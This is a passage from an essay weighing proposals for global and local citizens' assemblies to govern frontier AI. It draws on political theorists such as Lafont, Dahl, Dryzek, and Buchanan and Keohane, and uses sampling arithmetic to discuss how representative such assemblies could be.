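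Democracy Without Borders suggests that people in free countries may fear the influence of countries that are not free. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports majority support worldwide for a democratic world government and offers a similar explanation for lower support in free countries. Many respondents to the 2025 survey were neutral, so the levels of support and opposition are not firm, and the question did not mention AI or how the parliament would work. Still, the assembly would have to win over voters in the countries where free elections for it would be easiest to hold.

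### If the major powers stay outside

A convention can deny the United States and China a veto over its charter, but it cannot make them obey the charter. Strauss and Falk (2024) argue that an assembly that gets its authority directly from citizens could refute the claim that states are bound only by laws they have accepted. This might persuade a judge or a voter that a government ought to comply, but the American government would still control the police and courts that have power over American AI companies.

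Guerreschi and other supporters point to the International Criminal Court, which campaigners and smaller states helped to create without the major powers' agreement. More than 120 countries joined, and the court has convicted people. But the United States, China, Russia and India are not members, and the United States has imposed sanctions on the court's officials. An AI organisation with the same members would lack the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

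The American precedent is also less encouraging than it looks. Rhode Island refused to attend the 1787 convention and joined the union in 1790, after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it, but it was the smallest state and depended on its neighbours. Nine states had ratified before Virginia or New York, yet few people thought the union could work without those two, and its supporters campaigned hard to bring them in. The likely holdouts in AI are more like Virginia, because an agreement would probably need them to work.

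Guerreschi's other reply was that the shared laboratory would make membership attractive whatever the superpowers did. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* says members would gain advanced AI, more independence and a stronger bargaining position. But $15 billion is far less than the hundreds of billions that Belfield expected a frontier cluster to cost. The laboratory would also need large numbers of advanced chips, which the United States and its allies could refuse to sell.

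Guerreschi has since largely accepted the objection. In early 2026 he wrote that "even if 100 nations sign a perfect treaty", it would not matter unless the United States and China signed too. The group he now leads, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, says it has shifted from working with many states to persuading the people who influence President Trump's AI policy. It wants a treaty led by the United States and China. It had raised about $70,000 by late 2026. The new strategy is more realistic about who could stop the AI race, but it replaces an open convention with private meetings about two leaders' intentions.

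The UNPA avoids part of the problem because a General Assembly resolution would create it inside an organisation to which both powers belong. The resolution could pass even if both voted against it. Participation would be voluntary, so they could still decline to send members, and the United States could withhold some of the money. Giving the assembly binding authority would eventually require a Charter amendment or a new treaty, and their consent would then matter again.

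Thirty countries could still start an assembly by treaty and agree to act on some of its decisions at home. If the assembly recommended that developers publish safety tests before selling a model, each member could require this of any developer selling there. The companies would probably comply if the members included the EU or India, but if all 30 were as small as Barbados, the companies could stay out of those markets without losing much revenue.

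## Whether a sample of citizens can speak for the world

Unlike elected representatives, members of a citizens' assembly were not chosen by voters, so they need another reason why billions of people should take their conclusions seriously. The usual reason is that they resemble everyone else but have thought about the question for longer. Better design can resolve some doubts about this, but several philosophers would object even to a perfect sample.

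### What 100 seats can hold

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so each member of a 100-seat assembly stands for about 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. Most countries have no member. By comparison, each of the 40 residents in Snohomish County's assembly on AI stood for a little over 20,000 people.

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a global sample is less of a problem than it may seem. A random sample of a hundred people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points whether they come from one county or the whole world. But the world contains many more groups that a sample can miss.

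If organisers draw 100 people at random from the world's population, there is about a 37% chance that a group making up 1% of humanity will have no members in the sample. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the group, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99^100.

| Group's share of humanity | Number of people | Chance of no member with 100 seats | Chance of no member with 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
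| **1%** | 83 million | 37% | 0.004% |
| **0.1%** | 8.3 million | 90% | 37% |
| **0.01%** | 830,000 | 99% | 90% |

An assembly of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone from a group of 83 million people, and its margin of error would fall to about three percentage points. But 1,000 people are too many to hold a single conversation. If each member spoke for three minutes, one round would take 50 hours even without translation, longer than the whole 2026 climate assembly. The same round with 100 members would take five hours.

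### Quotas and small tables

Organisers can avoid much of this bad luck by stratifying the lottery, which means fixing the number of seats for each group and drawing names within it. If they reserve one seat for the group that makes up 1% of humanity, the 37% risk disappears. One person can also count towards several quotas, such as those for women, people over 60 and West Africans.

The assembly still has too few seats to cover every combination of traits. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of schooling and eight regions make 192 combinations, nearly twice the number of seats. The assembly could have the right number of women, South Asians and people without schooling, but no South Asian woman without schooling. Quotas also guarantee seats only for the groups that the organizers thought to include.

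In a study that the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) discusses in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as like themselves. They particularly wanted enough members who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, but they also wanted members from the opposing side. For AI, the trait might be having a job that software could take over, and an assembly balanced only by age and gender could easily have too few translators or call-centre workers.

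A larger assembly can still hold discussions if it splits up. A thousand members could sit at 125 tables of eight, where everyone would get to speak. But the ten or so members from our 1% group would sit at ten tables at most, leaving at least 115 without any. Reshuffling would help. If members sat with new companions each session, after ten sessions each would have met 70 people and have a roughly even chance of having met someone from the group. A big assembly is therefore much more reliable at including a small group's votes than at exposing other members to its arguments.

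Another option is to hold ten separate assemblies of 100 people on the same question. If nine of them reached the same recommendation, critics could hardly attribute it to who happened to be selected, though they could still attribute it to the question or the briefings, which would be the same in all ten.

### Who sets the question and chooses the experts

In *On Democracy*, Robert Dahl (1998) suggests asking whether the members of any association have final control over its agenda. Members of a global assembly usually don't. If the organisers ask how AI companies should make their next models safer, members will find it awkward to answer that the companies shouldn't build those models.

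*The Challenge of Global Deliberative Democracy*, an essay in favour of global assemblies, criticises superpowers' disproportionate influence over intergovernmental organisations. Whoever pays for an assembly can have a similar influence over it by choosing the question. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, partly addresses this problem with a permanent council of former assembly members, who choose the subjects for new assemblies. A global council would need steady funding, because it could not plan next year's question without knowing whether a foundation would renew its grant.

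The choice of experts matters almost as much, since members tend to believe them. Extinction Rebellion's *Basic standards for organizing citizens’ assemblies* would give every organisation working on the subject the right to present its opinion. Coordinators would identify these organisations but not select among them. For AI, hundreds of companies, universities, unions and churches would qualify. The standards allow for choosing representatives when there are too many, so someone would still have to decide which experts the members hear.

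Organisers could borrow from the courts by letting opposing sides each pick half the witnesses, and the members could choose a few more. Somebody would still have to decide what the sides were. Supporters and opponents of a pause on frontier AI are an obvious pair, but a researcher who thinks both neglect the harm AI is already doing would not fit on either side.

### Members who cannot speak freely

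Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* that without free speech, a free press and privacy, people cannot form and express political views with confidence, and elections become "a charade". Discussion probably suffers even more than voting, because people cannot keep what they say in a discussion secret, as they can with a ballot.

In a population-based lottery, about 18 of 100 members would live in China. Suppose that 60% of the other 82 support inspections of every frontier lab, and that the 18 vote against because they know their government is opposed. The proposal would get 49 votes and fail. An observer would see a divided world, even though a clear majority of the members who could speak freely were in favour.

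Where criticising the government is dangerous, secret ballots would help protect members, and those chosen by lottery can vote in secret because they have no voters to answer to. Organisers could also keep names out of transcripts and invite members to take part from another country. But a government may well know who was invited, especially if a local organisation did the recruiting, and members have to go home afterwards. Excluding these countries would silence their citizens completely. It seems better to include them and treat members' silence about their own government as missing evidence rather than agreement.

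### Lafont's objection to blind deference

Even if the organisers solved all of these problems, Lafont would object to letting the assembly decide, because everyone outside it would have to defer "blindly" to its members.

Lafont calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect that the decision will match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who chooses between candidates by tossing a coin. A voter who knows nothing about AI but picks a party that shares her values is not deferring blindly. Deference can still be blind when people consent to it. Lafont argues that citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator do not live in a democracy, even if they can later change their minds.

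Lafont argues that laws, unlike scientific theories, coerce people who have an equal right to make them, so while scientists can ignore a refuted theory, a majority owes the minority reasons that address the minority's actual views. A hundred people in a conference hall may persuade one another without persuading anyone outside. In Lafont's example, a majority favours legalising gene editing of human embryos. People who accept this only because the majority is probably right do not know whether the practice is justified because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh serious risks, and these reasons have different implications for their other beliefs.

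She applies the argument even to assemblies that only advise voters before a referendum. If 65% of voters support a proposal on its merits and another 15% with no opinion follow the assembly, opponents face 80% support. That looks overwhelming, but part of it comes from people who never considered the question.

Goodin (2020) replies in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that people can reasonably take account of others' judgement in many ways without giving up their own. Goodin gives the example of a citizen who defers to majorities because, under certain conditions, majority rule gets her what she wants most often. Lafont accepts that this deference is not blind, which seems to concede more than she intends. If 85 out of 100 members of a fair sample support a proposal after hearing the evidence, then probably between 78% and 92% of everyone else would have supported it too,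 had they heard the same evidence. Someone with no reason to think she is unusual can expect that she would have agreed.

Lafont says that outsiders have no more reason to identify with an assembly's majority than with its minority. This is hard to accept when the majority is large, because most outsiders would probably have voted with it too. The claim is much more convincing when the vote is 52 to 48, and for people who know that their values are rare, such as members of a small religious community.

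Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, want citizens to treat an assembly's recommendation as a signal. People who already agree with it don't need to examine the arguments, but those who are undecided or disagree should, as should everyone if the vote was close. Lafont finds this advice sensible and doesn't consider it blind deference. Bächtiger and Goldberg also doubt her preferred use of assemblies, to start a wider public debate, because polarised societies tend not to listen.

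*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the lottery chamber's proposals would face public scrutiny before becoming law. No elected chamber exists at the global level, but national parliaments could fill that role. Lafont's objection applies directly to One Project's binding assembly, but much less to an assembly that sends its recommendations to parliaments.

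People already defer blindly to AI companies. Few users of Claude had reason to expect Anthropic's staff to write the rules that the users would have written themselves. An advisory assembly looks like an improvement on this, but that doesn't answer Lafont, who rejects blind deference to experts as well as to the "randomly selected", according to *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*

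### Dahl's doubt

Dahl considered a hopeful analogy. Democracy began in city-states and later moved up to nations, so perhaps it could move up again. He rejected this "to my regret". Even in old democracies, he wrote, citizens find it extremely difficult to control foreign policy, and international organisations are further away still. The European Union had elections and a parliament, yet he thought that bargaining among elites, hierarchy and markets settled its main decisions. (The European Parliament has gained power since 1998.)

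For an international organisation to be as democratic as a democratic country, Dahl thought, it would need roughly the following:

- institutions that give people as much influence as they have at home
- citizens who know and care about its decisions as much as they do about national ones
- public debate and competition for office across borders
- representatives who can control its officials
- enough common identity for the losers to accept decisions that hurt them

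He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would meet all of these. In *On Democracy* he expected elites to settle most international decisions by bargaining, with democratic processes occasionally setting the outer limits, and he thought that calling this democratic would make the word meaningless. His chapter *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) concludes that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy".

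A lottery makes some of the conditions on the list unnecessary, because a hundred members can become well informed even if billions of people do not, and they need no parties or campaigns. It does not help with the last condition, since an engineer in Shenzhen or San Francisco who loses a job because an assembly recommended a pause still has to accept the judgement of strangers from 50 countries.

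Keohane and his colleagues think that critics like Dahl compare international bodies with an idealised picture of democracy at home. Real democracies give much power to unelected courts and central banks, partly to protect minorities and keep special interests in check. That is a good defence of some international bodies, but it also shows that they can be useful without being democratic, which Dahl could accept.

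Koenig-Archibugi's *Is global democracy possible?* (2011) tests the supposed necessary conditions for democracy against evidence about how countries became democratic. Kuyper and Dryzek cite it in *Real not Nominal Global Democracy* to argue that democracy does not require a shared culture, and point to India, Canada and South Africa. They add that states have usually created national identities rather than waited for them. But India created its identity with an army, a tax system and a parliament, and a citizens' assembly would have none of these.

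### Dryzek's case for global deliberation

John Dryzek, who also led the proposal for an assembly on genome editing, avoids much of Dahl's list by defining democracy differently. In *Global Democratization*, he argues that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to it, or their representatives, have the right, opportunity and capacity to take part in "consequential deliberation" about it. He considers officials accountable if they have to explain themselves, even if nobody can vote them out. Dryzek thinks this principle works as well for the world as for a village.

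Dryzek, Bächtiger and Milewicz, in *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly*, accept campaigners' basic reasons for an elected world assembly, but find it unimaginative to copy the institutions of existing democracies. Kuyper and Dryzek also think that transnational citizens' assemblies "look a lot more feasible than elected bodies". They treat democracy as a matter of degree, so they count small steps as progress, including better ways of holding officials to account and a wider range of opinions in negotiations.

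Kuyper and Dryzek were replying to Keohane, who had argued in 2015 that global democracy without the right foundations would be democracy in name only. One case they dispute is that of Kadi, a man whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a UN sanctions list. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU regulation imposing the freeze because it violated his fundamental rights. The next year, a Security Council resolution created an ombudsman to check such listings. Keohane saw a trade-off between rights and security, but Kuyper and Dryzek reply that checking whether listed people are really dangerous could improve both.

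The Kadi case is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a powerful global body from outside, but Kadi had a court that could annul a regulation, while a citizens' assembly can rely only on its arguments. This makes "consequential" a hard standard for Dryzek's theory to meet, and the 2021 climate assembly, which had little effect on climate policy, would struggle to meet it. The words "or their representatives" also presuppose an answer to Lafont's question of why a hundred strangers should count as anyone's representatives.

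Kuyper and Dryzek accept that some reforms may be hypocritical, but they cite the theorist Jon Elster's idea that hypocrisy can be civilising. A government that pretends to listen to citizens has to give respectable reasons in public and may end up acting on some of them, though it may also get better at pretending.

### Buchanan and Keohane's weaker standard

Even if global democracy is out of reach, people need a way to tell which global bodies deserve support. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) define a legitimate body as one with the right to rule, and look for a standard of legitimacy between two that they reject.

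The first possible basis for a global institution's legitimacy is that governments agreed to it. But many governments abuse their citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak democracy may have little real choice about joining a body like the WTO. The second is that everyone in the world has an equal say. They think this is impossible for the foreseeable future because there is no global public used to discussing common problems.

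Their "Complex Standard" has several parts:

1. **Consent.** Democratic states that respect rights continue to agree to the body, though not necessarily every one of them.
2. **Minimal morality.** It does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights.
3. **Benefit.** It does something useful that no feasible alternative would do much better.
4. **Integrity.** Its conduct matches its own rules and aims.
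5. **Openness to challenge.** It justifies its main policies in public and gives outsiders the information to contest them. They can also contest its goals and the choice of people it answers to.

The more of the middle three conditions a body meets, the stronger its claim, and an emergency might excuse failing one or two. Openness matters partly because outsiders often cannot check whether a body meets the other conditions. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a seller who won't let a mechanic look at a used car. They also warn that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people, and write that the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.

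An AI inspectorate could meet this standard without a citizens' assembly. It would have to publish what it inspected, explain controversial decisions and answer its critics. Buchanan and Keohane expect NGOs to do most of the monitoring and national parliaments to impose the penalties. An assembly could add monitors who do not depend on an NGO's donors, though they would rely on NGOs or journalists to learn what the inspectors had left out.

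The standard fits frontier AI badly in one respect. It doesn't require China's consent, because Buchanan and Keohane think giving undemocratic governments a veto would be too harmful. An inspectorate approved only by democracies might have the right to rule but still be shut out of China's data centres. The inspectorate would then do less good, which weakens its claim to that right under the third condition.

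### The case for local assemblies

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would focus on local and regional engagement instead, an approach they call AI localism. They cite a database of 153 examples kept by the GovLab, a research group that Stefaan Verhulst co-founded. Claudia Chwalisz heads DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, so the paper is not an argument against assemblies as such.

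They argue that local people know how AI affects their own hospitals and schools, and that people trust a process more when they can see it and influence it. They add that a community that has helped write the rules is more likely to tolerate the technology. They cite the 2021 climate assembly as a warning, because they consider its declaration too general to put into practice and find it hard to name any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the people involved.

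Abiri's case for institutions that the public already recognises also supports starting locally, particularly since Abiri wants them to give their reasons in forms that local people find credible. A global assembly starts without that recognition, even if its sample is good.

Some decisions about frontier AI cannot be local, though. A city can keep a chatbot out of its clinics, but it can't decide how fast a company on another continent trains the next model, or stop thieves from stealing it. If a city banned large training runs, they would mostly move somewhere else. Vlerick's *Towards Global Cooperation* argues for a global citizens' assembly on the grounds that, in problems that need global policy, each party is typically tempted to let the others make the sacrifice. Dahl, despite his doubts about international democracy, also thought that small units could not cope alone with defence,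 the economy and much else; Athens, for example, governed itself but still lost to Macedon.

An assembly in California would be near several of the leading labs and a government with some power over them. But it would leave out nearly everyone else who uses the labs' models, and people began looking for a global body because of that kind of exclusion.

Verhulst and Chwalisz accept that governance should have both local and global layers, so the disagreement is mainly about which to fund first. Local assemblies have a stronger case for funding on questions about AI in schools, clinics and policing, where someone nearby can act on their conclusions. They could also help prepare for decisions about the pace of frontier AI or the acceptable level of risk, but if 500 towns each set a different limit, AI labs would have no common rule to follow.

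### Organised publics

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that both local and global assemblies may overlook how people usually get their way in politics. They think that plans built on lotteries and deliberation promise "democracy without politics", in which calm individuals reason together and nobody fights for power.

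Farrell and Han see democracy as a game without a final round. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win, and parties, unions and movements keep them organised until then. These groups also teach their members to bargain. An assembly that meets once and disbands can't keep people organised or teach them to bargain, so a policy it recommends may have no one to defend it when circumstances change.

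One example is the American system for deciding which patients get a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists at first dominated the decade-long debate over a new algorithm, but later had to include patients and donors' families. Few were entirely happy with the result, but most could accept it, partly because the same people had to keep dealing with one another.

The other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and organisations, and 500 childcare centres. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which outraged some of the coalition's members and pleased others. Years of regular meetings had taught their leaders to negotiate, and the coalition held together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-seat majority.

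Both examples took place within one country, where somebody had the authority to adopt an algorithm or pass a law. Neither was quick, and a ten-year argument about frontier AI would end too late to affect several generations of models. Organised groups also leave out people whom a lottery can reach. AI companies are among the best organised groups, while a coalition probably won't reach a farmer in rural Peru who has never used a chatbot and belongs to no group with a position on AI.

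Farrell and Han admit that they exaggerate the contrast, and they give citizens' juries an "important subsidiary role". Youngs (2022) takes a similar middle position in *Closing the Gap Between Citizen Participation and Mainstream Politics*, arguing that Europe's assemblies need much closer ties to ordinary democratic politics to have an effect. An assembly on AI could invite unions, parties and patients' groups to give evidence, then send its recommendations to them and to governments at the same time. A union that liked a recommendation could still be campaigning for it five years after the assembly had ended.
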